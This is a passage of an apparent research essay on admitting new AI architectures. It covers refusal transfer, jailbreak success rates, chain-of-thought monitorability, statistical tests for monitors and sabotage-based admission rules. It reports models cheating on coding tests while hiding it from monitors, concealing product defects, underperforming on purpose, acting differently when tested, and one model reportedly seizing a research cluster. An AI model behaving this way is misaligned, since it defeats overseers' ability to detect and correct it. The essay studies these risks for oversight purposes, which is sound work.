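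Safety training had left a trace even when LLaDA answered unsafely. Signs of refusal appeared during generation in 98 per cent of its unsafe answers, but refusal words appeared in the final text of only 4.1 per cent, compared with 98 per cent of its safe answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues then changed the sampling program to lock in a refusal that persisted through the early steps. This made attacks succeed less often without changing the weights.

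If safety depends on the sampling program, admission has to cover that program as well as the network. The LLaDA results also may not apply to DiffusionGemma, whose sampler can revise every position until generation ends.

*A2D* (2025) takes another approach, training the model to refuse from any position and at any step. The researchers had to add this on top of the models' existing safety training because the original training pipelines were not public. Outsiders testing whether standard safety training works on a new design will often face the same obstacle.

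### Running a looped model with fewer loops

Whoever runs a looped model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops take less compute. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measures how reducing the number of loops affects safety in the Ouro models, which normally run four. The researchers discarded garbled answers, which a grader might mistake for harmful help. The table gives results for two of the models.

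| Model | Loops | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests that got real help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% |
| | 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% |
| | 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| | 2 | 78.3% | 5.4% |
| | 1 | 51.7% | 34.4% |

When the smaller model's loops were halved, its mathematics performance fell modestly, but its help with harmful requests rose more than fivefold. An operator who checked only mathematics would miss that rise. A probe could still identify harmful requests almost perfectly after a single loop, so the models still represented the danger even though they had lost much of their tendency to refuse.

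For comparison, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary transformer, and tracked its refusal gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen kept 62.5 per cent of its mathematical ability and 89.4 per cent of its refusal gap. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, run with one loop, kept 39.8 per cent of its mathematical ability and only 16.1 per cent of its refusal gap. The difference may come from looping, but Ouro and Qwen differ in many other ways, and refusal fell clearly faster than mathematics in only one of the three Ouro models tested.

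A trigger based on opaque serial depth would miss this problem, because running fewer loops reduces that depth. The admission decision for a looped design should specify the loop counts that reviewers have tested.

Safety training can be adapted to the design. When Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B in the standard way, on the output of the final loop, the model became safe at one loop mainly by refusing nearly everything, including 98.3 per cent of harmful requests and 86.5 per cent of harmless ones, a gap of 11.8 points. Training on the output of a randomly chosen loop for each example raised the gap to 39.9 points with no loss of accuracy at full depth, but the model still refused 58.5 per cent of harmless requests at one loop. On Huginn, a looped model of a different type, the rate of harmful help after standard training was 19.4 per cent when the model ran four of its 32 loops. Training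 on randomly chosen loops kept the rate at or below 4.0 per cent at every depth.

Random-depth training may not be enough against determined attackers. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks tailored to each loop count. They found that extra loops made Ouro safer on plain requests but could make it less safe under attack. Training on all four depths together worked no better than DPO, a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. After DPO, attacks still succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time on the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 44.9 per cent on the 2.6-billion one.

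The same training had opposite effects even on two sizes of the same design. Training on example replies lowered the smaller model's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 29.1 to 21.2 per cent, but raised the larger model's from 30.2 to 41.4 per cent. A reviewer who tested only the smaller model would have wrongly expected the larger one's rate to fall too.

Wang, Qi and colleagues did much better with their own method, SafeBridge, which cut attack success to 4.6 and 9.9 per cent. SafeBridge gives later loops their own parameters and a direct connection to the internal state of an earlier loop. These additions change the architecture, so the repair might need review under staged admission.

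### State-space and mixture-of-experts models

State-space models such as Mamba provide the most encouraging evidence that safety training can work similarly across designs. Bosco and Srinivasan took the refusal direction from a transformer and rotated it into the internal vectors of Falcon-Mamba. Removing the rotated direction weakened Falcon-Mamba's refusals about as much as removing its own refusal direction, while removing a random direction had far less effect. The two models represented refusal in much the same way, even though they process text very differently. The result was weaker on RWKV-6, another recurrent model.

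A shared representation does not guarantee robustness. One simple attack succeeded against Falcon-Mamba 98 per cent of the time before the researchers intervened. The models differed in data and training, so neither the similarity nor the weakness can be attributed to architecture alone. *CLASP* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks on the running memory of part-Mamba models, notes that such models have vulnerabilities that pure transformers lack. A collection of attacks developed on transformers would not test for these.

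In mixture-of-experts models, refusal may depend on which experts handle a request. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared how models route harmful and harmless prompts. In OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token, a few experts accounted for much of the difference. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the difference was spread more evenly across experts, perhaps because a small number of large experts cannot specialise as much. The finding does not show how often refusal fails, but it suggests that changing the number of experts could be a reason to repeat safety tests.

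### Two models, one recipe

Comparing released models rarely reveals the effect of architecture. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks succeeded about 19 per cent of the time on Gemma 2, 34 per cent on Gemma 3 and 12 per cent on Gemma 4. The study suggests, as an unconfirmed explanation, that architectural changes made to let Gemma 3 process images may have disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 also processes images, and the generations differ in more than architecture.

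An admission body would want a matched pair of models, with the same data and safety recipe but different architectures, and would compare them on four properties.

- **Refusal.** Testers would send both models harmful requests, harmless requests that sound similar, and attacks developed separately against each model.
- **Honesty.** They would give both models a fact and a reason to hide it, for instance by having them sell a product with a known defect.
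- **Behaviour in unfamiliar settings.** The tests would cover situations absent from the safety training, such as long tasks with tools, and every run-time setting the design offers, such as loop count or number of denoising steps.
- **Persistence.** The developer would give both models the same further training on something harmless, such as coding, and the testers would repeat the tests. If harmful help rose from 2 to 4 per cent on the reference model but from 2 to 15 on the new one (invented figures), the first round alone would have missed the difference.

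It can be hard to define what counts as "the same recipe" on a new design. For example, a developer has to choose which loop of a looped model to train on, a choice that does not exist for an ordinary transformer. The best solution may be to train the new design twice, once with the recipe changed as little as possible and once with the recipe adapted to the design. The first result would indicate how far experience with the old design applies, and the second would indicate whether the new design can be made safe at all.

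As with monitorability, one pair of models would not be enough. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 small models with one architecture, using 25 sets of pre-training data and three random seeds for each. They safety-trained each model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, then measured how closely models agreed on which of 3,212 attack prompts worked. Two safety-trained copies of the same pre-trained model had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pre-training seed differed, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data differed too.

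If a new architecture fails on different prompts from the reference, the difference may only reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The attack template that worked best on one model was still the best after pre-training with a new seed in only 27 per cent of pairs, so testers should search for attacks on each model afresh. The overall success rate of attacks depended more on the data, but differences between pre-training runs on the same data still accounted for about a third of the variation.

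Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma approximate a matched pair. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by converting the finished, safety-trained Gemma 4, using less than a tenth of the original training budget. The converted model can still write from left to right, with slightly worse performance. Testers could therefore put the same requests to Gemma 4, to DiffusionGemma writing left to right, and to DiffusionGemma using diffusion. A difference between the first two would point to the extra training, and a difference between the last two to the way the model generates text. This would test whether safety behaviour survives conversion, which is common because it saves so much computing power. It would not test whether the same safety training works on a model that uses diffusion from the start.

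Google's model card, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, gives figures for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on 15 tests of ability. For safety, it gives no figures and says only that both models do significantly better than the older Gemma 3. Publishing the safety figures would be an easy first step.

The studies above supply most of the methods needed for a full comparison, but they don't include one. Chang and colleagues held the recipe fixed and varied the seed, while Azizi and colleagues varied which loop they trained. Both measured refusal, which is easier to score than honesty. Researchers also need a better theory of when trained behaviour persists. In December 2026, Apollo Research called for a science of why reinforcement learning makes some of a model's traits more common, which would help predict whether good behaviour will last.

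### Why good behaviour is not proof of good values

If the new design does as well as the reference on all four properties, safety training may have given both models the intended values, or the new model may have learned to behave well in situations that resemble tests. Either would produce the same scores, so more tests of the same type would not show which is true.

A new architecture makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Developers trust safety training partly because they have watched ordinary transformers in real use for several years, and a new design has no such record. If the new design also does more of its reasoning out of sight, overseers are less likely to notice when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. As monitorability falls, developers have to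 rely more on training while its results become harder to check.

A trained behaviour can be narrow. In the looped Ouro models, refusals were more like a response that depends on the final loop than a general aversion to doing harm.

Test results can still count against a design, since bad behaviour shows that the training failed. For evidence that the training worked, reviewers would need to combine good behaviour with checks on what caused it, such as validated readings of internal states and audits with deliberately planted flaws. Even then, they could claim only that known methods had found no sign of bad values.

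### Repairing a design and submitting it again

The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose scores written reasoning by how much easier it makes the output to predict. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with reasoning z and output o. The reward for attempt i is

r<sub>i</sub> = (1/|o<sub>i</sub>|) × [ln p(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>i</sub>) − ln((1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> p(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>k</sub>))],

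where |o<sub>i</sub>| is the length of the output in tokens and p is the probability the model gives that output after the stated reasoning. Suppose there are four attempts and the output is one token long. The model gives it a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other attempts. The average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning were empty filler, all four probabilities would be about the same and the reward would be close to zero.

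Adding a cap on high rewards focuses the training on the least informative reasoning. An added penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code.

The first of Bakker and Anwar's three damaged models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to reason more briefly. A language model graded how complete and readable its reasoning was. On a set of difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56 per cent of the lost score and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the lost score.

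The second was a small coding model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4 per cent of its cheating before the repair and 37.4 per cent afterwards, with few extra false alarms. The model also cheated less often, on 26.6 per cent of attempts, down from 86.3 per cent. Rewarding longer reasoning raised detection to only 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the gain.

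The third model, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and described a monitor that looks for plans to do so. After the repair, it denied defects in 24.5 per cent of cases, down from 55.6, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of those denials, up from 39.5.

The repair changed the models' behaviour as well as their reasoning. This is welcome, but it means that only part of the improvement in monitoring scores comes from the same behaviour becoming more visible. The monitor still missed most of the coding model's cheating. Bakker and Anwar say further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

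For staged admission, the main gap is that all three damaged models were ordinary transformers. The method needs the probability of an output given the reasoning before it, which a left-to-right model provides directly. A diffusion model only approximates such probabilities, and it may generate its reasoning and answer together, with each influencing the other. In a latent reasoning model, the method could make the written reasoning more informative, but it would not make the vectors that carry the rest of the reasoning readable.

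Other repairs use different training signals. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that three methods improved monitorability across several models. One of them rewards the model according to how another model judges its reasoning and answers. This signal is riskier because, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues, training on a proxy for good behaviour also partly rewards misbehaviour that the proxy misses. Bakker and Anwar's method does not directly train the model to deceive a monitor. A reviewer should therefore ask which signal a repair used.

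A developer might also prevent the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had earlier used the same measure during reinforcement learning to keep reasoning informative (*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, 2026). In either case, admission would have to require the extra training, because another developer could otherwise build on the same architecture without it and have the original problem.

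## How much evidence is enough, and whether to judge designs or results

Reviewers must use interpretability readings, monitoring scores and refusal rates to decide whether to admit an architecture. Existing proposals give no rule for this decision. The Frontier Model Forum asked for "similar" insight without defining the word, and Engels and colleagues called DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 similarly monitorable without first setting a threshold. Medical statisticians typically make such decisions with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new option is worse than an old one by no more than a margin set in advance.

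### Testing that a monitor is no worse

An ordinary statistical test treats two things as the same unless there is strong evidence that they differ. Small studies rarely produce such evidence, so a developer could pass by testing very little. Suppose a monitor catches 19 of 20 planted acts of misbehaviour on the reference design and 17 of 20 on the new one. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, yet these results are compatible with a fall of about 25 percentage points in the monitor's true catch rate.

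A non-inferiority test reverses the assumption. The reviewer presumes that the new design is worse by at least the margin, and the developer has to produce enough data to overturn this. Let p<sub>R</sub> and p<sub>N</sub> be the monitor's true catch rates on the reference and the new design, and d the margin. The number of test episodes the developer needs on each design is roughly

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>R</sub>(1 − p<sub>R</sub>) + p<sub>N</sub>(1 − p<sub>N</sub>)] / (d − (p<sub>R</sub> − p<sub>N</sub>))².

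The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on how much risk of error the reviewer accepts. With z<sub>α</sub> at 1.645, a design exactly at the margin has a 5 per cent chance of passing. With z<sub>β</sub> at 0.842, a design with the assumed catch rate has an 80 per cent chance of passing, which is the test's power.

If the monitor catches 95 per cent of misbehaviour on both designs and the margin is 5 points, n is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.05², or about 235. If the true rate on the new design is 93 per cent, only 3 of the 5 points are left for sampling error, and n rises to about 774.

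| True catch rate on the new design | Room left under the margin | Episodes needed per design |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 6 points | 148 |
| 95% | 5 points | 235 |
| 94% | 4 points | 402 |
| 93% | 3 points | 774 |
| 91% | 1 point | about 8,000 |

A slightly worse design can therefore pass, but its developer has to pay for much more testing.

The reviewer calculates the largest loss that the data leave plausible and compares it with the margin. Suppose the monitor catches 223 of 235 episodes on the reference design and 221 of 235 on the new one. The observed loss is 0.9 percentage points and the largest plausible loss is 4.3, so the new design passes. If the monitor had caught only 218 on the new design, the observed loss would be only 2.1 points, but the largest plausible loss would be 5.8 and the design would fail.

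The formula assumes that episodes are independent, but in AI testing they often are not. If the 235 episodes come from five trained models, 47 from each, then episodes from the same model will tend to have similar outcomes. With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, the 235 episodes would provide only about as much information as 42 independent ones. A developer could run thousands more episodes on the same five models and learn little, because those episodes wouldn't show how other training runs would turn out.

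A catch rate alone is also too easy to improve, because a monitor can catch more misbehaviour just by flagging more. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, address the same problem in diagnostic software that its makers keep updating. They accept an update only if it is non-inferior (not worse by more than a set margin) on both the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy ones it clears, and better on at least one. A reviewer of architectures could set one margin for how far the catch rate may fall and another for how far the false alarm rate may rise. Requiring an improvement on one of these measures matters less here, because developers usually change a design to gain ability or save money, not to make monitoring easier.

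Each extra test makes it harder for a good design to be admitted. A design with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33 per cent chance of passing all five. To raise that to 80 per cent, the developer would need about 430 episodes per design on each test instead of 235. A design that falls short of the margin on any one test still has at most a 5 per cent chance of admission, so the reviewer does not need to tighten the individual tests.

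### Choosing the margin

A 5-point margin would allow a monitor's catch rate to fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which doubles the share of misbehaviour it misses. Suppose a model would need three undetected acts to do serious harm, and the developer would shut it down after a single catch. If the monitor's misses are independent, the model's chance of completing all three acts rises from 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, to 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If the monitor has a blind spot that the model can exploit repeatedly, the chances are closer to 5 and 10 per cent. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for, so a model that designs its own successor needs a narrower margin than one that answers customers' questions.

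The margin also has to be smaller than the tool's benefit. In the *AuditBench* experiments, tools that read or altered internal states added an average of only 6.7 points to an investigator's success rate, even on the easiest group of models. With a 5-point margin, a new design could lose about three quarters of that benefit and still count as no worse.

Narrower margins require many more test episodes. If the true catch rate is 95 per cent on both designs, a 2-point margin takes about 1,470 episodes per design and a 1-point margin about 5,870. Automated monitoring tests can run that many, but audits with planted flaws cannot, because each independent result requires training another model. *AuditBench* used 56 models. If a developer trained 56 for each design, counted each as one success or failure, and auditors succeeded about half the time, the smallest margin the comparison could support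 would be about 24 points. A reviewer could therefore require a narrow margin in monitoring tests, but for now would have to treat audits as a check for large failures.

### What a clean record proves

Some tests look for events that should never happen, such as a model copying itself out of the company's servers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

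p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may still be far too high, since it would allow 1,000 failures a day at a company whose agents carry out a million tasks daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. The trials must also differ in more than wording. Three thousand rewordings of 30 situations might be worth little more than 30 trials, which would bound the rate at only about 10 per cent.

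The bound on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. If the testers sampled ordinary requests, it covers those, but not an attacker who searches for the one request that works or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as GPT-6 Astra often did. More trials of the same type would shrink the bound without addressing either problem. A clean record is therefore good evidence against frequent accidents but weak evidence against deliberate misbehaviour. Planting flaws and trying to provoke sabotage are more informative tests for deliberate misbehaviour.

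### Losses that add up across successors

A developer that keeps improving its designs will need to apply for admission repeatedly. If the reviewer compares each new design with the last one admitted, each can be worse than the last by the full margin. With a 5-point margin, five successive designs can each be judged no worse than the one before while the monitor's catch rate falls from 95 to 70 per cent. The monitor would then miss six times as much misbehaviour as at the start.

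That is the steepest fall the rule permits, and it would rarely happen by luck, because a design exactly at the margin passes only one test in twenty. But a smaller loss often passes. With 774 episodes per design, a design that is 2 points worse passes 80 per cent of the time, and five such steps add up to a loss of 10 points. Automated design search adds to the risk because a developer can submit many candidates. If a developer submitted 20 designs, all exactly at the margin, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 per cent.

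Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated it for medical software with a margin of 0.05. In one simulation, each proposed update was slightly worse on one measure and improved by half as much on the other, and the two measures switched roles with each update. In another, the proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the share of sick patients that the approved software detected at the end.

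| Approval rule | Proposals that steadily decline | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved model | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the last approved model led to a clear decline in the first simulation. Always comparing with the first model prevented this but did badly in the second simulation, because once the software had improved, an update could be much worse than the current version and still beat the original. Only the rule that compared each update with every earlier approved model did well in both.

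For architectures, this means keeping the first reference model and adding admitted successors as further references. Suppose the original transformer has a catch rate of 95 per cent, and the first admitted successor has 97. A later design at 91 per cent would be within 5 points of the original but 6 points below the successor, so it should fail. The developer would have to keep the old models working and run them on the same tests as the new one, since a score from three years earlier would reflect easier tests and weaker attacks.

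This protection can also hold back good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose every proposal was a real improvement, the software in use detected an average of 75.3 per cent of cases under the strict rule, compared with 79.0 per cent if every update was accepted. They also found that their policies for limiting errors could not work indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates. As a possible solution, they suggested that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

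A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such procedures also control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In the original simulations, when the ranking of the models kept changing over time, the strict rule approved updates that did worse on average than the first model. AI developers face a severe form of this problem because the tasks, the attacks and the models' awareness of tests all change between generations.

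### Whether one kind of evidence can make up for another

Requiring a pass on every test assumes that every test is necessary, and developers will argue that some are not. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its lower monitorability, partly because the model followed restrictions more often than its predecessor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described the result as AI that may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. Whether the safety gains can compensate for the loss of monitorability depends on which failures each kind of evidence covers.

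*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) offers a way to work out how much evidence is enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It can rest on the claim that the system is unable to cause one, that controls would stop it, or that it would reliably choose not to. Developers have mostly relied on the first claim, which becomes harder to defend as models improve.

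Schulz's proposed case has two parts:

1. Without written reasoning, the model lacks the ability to cause the catastrophe.
2. If the model uses written reasoning to gain that ability, a monitor will detect it.

The argument requires the model to be unable to plan the dangerous act without the monitor noticing. The chain of thought can otherwise be an incomplete or dishonest record of what the model computes. For example, the model may reason silently about harmless matters or write things that play no part in its answer.

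To test the first part, a developer runs the usual tests of dangerous ability but prevents the model from reasoning in writing. These tests can overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if it uses its reply to take notes. They can underestimate it if the model underperforms on purpose, or if testers don't allow filler text, which looks harmless but can improve performance by giving the model more positions in which to compute. Underestimating is the dangerous error when deciding whether to admit an architecture. Looping and latent reasoning directly threaten this part of the case.

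To test the second part, the developer helps the model hide its reasoning and checks whether the monitor still catches it. Schulz argues that the amount of help should depend on the claim. If the monitor is supposed to protect a widely used model, testers should give the model every kind of help that a prompt could contain, because the model may come across such material in use. If the monitor only has to work while the developer examines the model before release, the developer can keep that material away from the model. Training is harder to account for. Models trained hard enough against a monitor learn to evade it, so testers need to compare the pressure in the test with that in the model's real training. Schulz calls this an open problem.

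Even excellent monitoring cannot make up for a failure in the first part of the case. Suppose a model can complete a harmful task without written reasoning in 20 per cent of attempts, and a chain-of-thought monitor catches 99 per cent of the rest. The monitor then catches at most 79 per cent overall, and a perfect monitor would add less than one percentage point. Averaging the scores for the two parts would hide this limit.

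A different tool can compensate if it covers the same gap. Schulz would allow designs such as Coconut, which reasons in vectors, if developers can translate the vectors into something a monitor can read. Validated interpretability or a monitor that watches the model's actions could therefore replace some written reasoning. Good results from safety training are a poor substitute, because it becomes harder to be certain of them as the model's reasoning becomes less informative.

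Two tools aimed at the same failure may miss the same cases. If one monitor misses 5 per cent of sabotage and another misses 20 per cent, together they miss 1 per cent when their errors are independent and 5 per cent when the second misses everything the first does. A developer that claims one monitor makes up for the other's weakness should therefore have to test them together. A sensible admission standard would set a minimum level of protection against each way harm could occur and let the developer choose the combination of tools that meets it.

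### Judging results instead of designs

If the combined result is what matters, a rule might not need to mention architecture. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed such a rule in an online forum in 2026. Developers would agree to use a model inside the company only if it failed to get sophisticated sabotage past a monitor, even after testers had made a good effort to elicit that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice.

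Hubinger argued that companies' current risk reports depend above all on the claim that their models cannot sabotage work covertly, and that this claim depends heavily on the models' written reasoning. In his view, hidden reasoning is bad almost entirely because it makes sabotage easier to conceal. People who favour new architectures generally reply that oversight will still work on these designs. They should be able to prove this in a test if they are right, and the test should stop them if they are wrong, so both sides could accept the rule without first agreeing about architecture.

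In the kind of test he had in mind, a model is given an ordinary task and a harmful one to complete secretly, while a monitor of similar ability watches. The test measures whether the model could fool the monitor, regardless of whether it would choose to do so on its own.

Hubinger considered elicitation the hardest part to specify. Testers could begin by training the model directly on tasks that involve evading monitors, and he expected current models to fail even with that training. He thought this test would become too severe as models improve, and that testers should then apply only about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model could realistically have experienced in its own training.

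That standard assumes developers know what pressure their training applied, and they may not. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed models' written reasoning to the system judging their behaviour. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error of the same type had also affected Opus 4.6, though in far fewer episodes. A developer that underestimates the pressure will run too weak a test, so testers should probably leave a generous margin for such mistakes.

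If a model failed, the developer could still get it admitted by improving the monitoring until the model could no longer get past it, or by undoing whatever had made the model harder to monitor. The rule would also cover models that became harder to monitor for reasons a list of permitted designs would miss, such as greater intelligence.

### The case for a rule on designs

Critics in the same discussion preferred Hubinger's proposal to no commitment, but they wanted a rule about architecture, mainly because it would take effect before a company pays for training. By the time testers can evaluate a large model, many people have spent months on it and the company has strong reasons to use it. Reasonable people can also disagree about the results, because it is debatable how much elicitation is fair and how closely a test resembles real use. The critics expected the decision to lean towards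 deployment every time. Returning to the old architecture would mean repeating an enormously expensive training run, so a company would be more likely to try some extra training to repair the model's monitorability and declare the problem solved.

A developer passes Hubinger's test if it finds no successful sabotage, so it has an incentive to elicit sabotage half-heartedly. By the rule of three, if none of 300 attempts succeeds, the success rate is probably below 1 per cent, but only for attempts as skilful as those the testers elicited. A developer that runs too few episodes is less likely to pass a non-inferiority test, but that test doesn't protect against weak elicitation either, because a monitor will catch clumsy sabotage on both designs.

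The critics also objected that sabotage tests cover only behaviours people already know to look for. Written reasoning sometimes reveals a problem that nobody had thought to test for. A new design could pass every existing test and still no longer produce written reasoning that reveals such problems. Audits in which investigators search for a planted flaw without knowing what it is come closer to measuring this loss, though somebody still has to think of the flaw.

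Another objection is that a new architecture might make no immediate difference to unwritten reasoning but cause it to improve faster with each generation. This invented example gives each generation's time horizon without written reasoning.

| Generation | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Second | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Third | 16 minutes | 36 minutes |
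| Fourth | 32 minutes | 108 minutes |

A matched comparison in the first generation would show no difference between the designs. The gap in the second generation might look like ordinary variation. By the time the gap was obvious, the company would have built its software, hardware and research around the new design. Some people also worry that hidden reasoning makes a model more likely to scheme, meaning to pretend to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. A test of whether a monitor can catch sabotage would not address that worry.

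Hubinger's side argued that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a promising architecture with clear evidence that it harms oversight than with a prediction, so the better time to argue may be after the first training run has supplied that evidence and before the next one begins. This is plausible if the harm appears quickly. The critics replied that such evidence might not exist until after several generations, when changing course would be hardest, and that political interest might have faded by then.

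Experiments can also partly answer the trend objection. A developer could train small models of several sizes on both designs and compare how fast unwritten ability grows with size. In the example, a reviewer who saw one design's horizon double and the other's triple would have grounds to refuse the second while the models were still cheap to train. Hubinger's rule applies to every new model, so it would also block the faster-growing design once that design's hidden reasoning was good enough for sabotage. The block would come late, but no one would have to identify the architecture as the cause.

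Another participant doubted that anyone could write an enforceable ban, because "neuralese" covers too many things. A written chain of thought can become unreadable through training alone, and no rule about design would prevent that. But architectures that allow unlimited computation between readable points can be defined precisely in mathematical terms, so a narrower rule on depth is feasible. One commenter gave such architectures perhaps a 25 per cent chance of becoming a problem, and thought this less likely than the gradual decay of written reasoning but much more dangerous if it happened.

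Verification is difficult under either rule. *What is neuralese?*, a forum post about GPT-6 Astra, agrees that the test should be actual damage to monitoring, not whether a particular step is recurrent. But it points out that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's assurances about the number of steps or monitorability. It adds that a model built on the same architecture had already taken control of an OpenAI research cluster, and that outsiders learned of this only by luck. After an episode like that, it would be hard to trust a results rule that relies on a company's own account of its results.

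### Combining the two rules

One critic suggested adopting both rules. The limit on design would apply before training, and the test of results would apply to every finished model. The limit would relieve some of the pressure on the later decision. Interpretability researchers would gain time to develop tools for designs that are currently too opaque.

Staged admission is a version of this combination, and it has a difficulty from each side. It limits designs but makes an exception for architectures that pass the tests, so people can still dispute what the results mean when deciding whether to admit one. Two features should make that dispute easier to handle. The developer has not yet built the large model it is asking to build, so it loses much less if it is refused. Also, under a non-inferiority test, unclear evidence keeps the design out until the data are good enough, whereas the critics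 expected a disputed result on a finished model to end in deployment.

Both advantages disappear if the standard is negotiable. Redwood Research recommends that companies publish in advance what evidence would convince them that a suspect architecture does not reduce monitorability, and how they would weigh monitorability against performance. It also recommends that they disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes into such architectures. A company that has already committed a third of its researchers to a design is unlikely to judge it impartially, and disclosure would let outsiders know about that commitment before the results came in.

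The same proposal would reduce the dispute over elicitation by testing at several levels of effort. Testers would begin with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, then train the model to evade the monitor, and report all the results. If a monitor catches sabotage at every level on the reference design but fails at the second level on the new one, a reviewer can see that the new design is harder to monitor without deciding which level is realistic. Redwood also proposes that researchers examine misbehaviour from real use and check how much of the decision and planning the model had written down. These cases are messier than planted ones, but they don't depend on testers imagining them first.

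Requiring a minimum score on a test can make the test less useful, because developers start to optimise for it. The critic who suggested combining the rules was therefore also interested in a softer rule for monitorability, under which companies would commit to publishing results checked by an outside body but would not have to reach a particular score. This would allow a wider range of tests, including some too new or too easily manipulated to decide admission. An admission procedure could require a design to pass a few well-understood tests and require its developer to report and explain the results of a larger set.

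Combining a design rule with a test of results means deciding whether the test also applies to models on permitted designs. If it does, it would block an ordinary transformer that became able to sabotage work undetected, even though its architecture had been admitted. Exempting permitted designs would remove the main benefit of testing results, which is that it works whatever the cause of the danger. But applying the test to them could halt the most advanced models at every company until monitoring improved. One supporter of Hubinger's proposal welcomed this as a cap on the kind of progress that makes models harder to oversee. Companies that would gladly accept limits on an exotic architecture may be much less willing to accept a halt to their most advanced models.

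## Provisional use at limited scale

A developer cannot show that safety tools work on a design until it has built a model capable enough to test. Huginn, for instance, followed instructions too poorly for a proper monitorability test. But a model capable enough for the hardest tests may already be dangerous if the tools fail. For example, testers need a model that is fairly skilled at sabotage to learn whether a monitor would catch skilled sabotage.

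Provisional admission lets developers scale up a design in steps. At each step, the model should be capable enough for the tests to be informative and confined enough that a failure would do little harm. Such a step may not always exist. If the ability that makes a test informative also makes the model dangerous, developers have to limit what the model can access and do, because keeping it small won't help.

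### What a developer can limit

| Limit | Risk it mainly reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Building a far more capable model than intended | Better methods get more ability from the same compute |
| Measured capability | Tools failing on a model that could do serious harm | Tests may understate ability |
| Number of copies | Many failures before anyone reacts | A single copy can do damage |
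| Users | Deliberate misuse | Trusted users may rely on the model too much |
| Permitted tasks | Mistakes where the stakes are high | The model may go beyond its task |
| Network access | Escape and attacks on outside systems | The barrier may have holes |
| Access to AI research | A faulty model shaping its successors | People may still build on its ideas |

A compute limit is easy to apply because the developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to capability when the architecture changes, since developers adopt looping partly to get more from the same resources. The developer would also need a capability limit, with tests during training so that it could stop before the model exceeded that limit.

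Limiting the number of copies gives people time to react. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task in 10,000 and each copy completes 50 tasks a day. Twenty copies would cause one such failure every ten days on average, and staff could investigate each one, but 20,000 copies would cause 100 a day.

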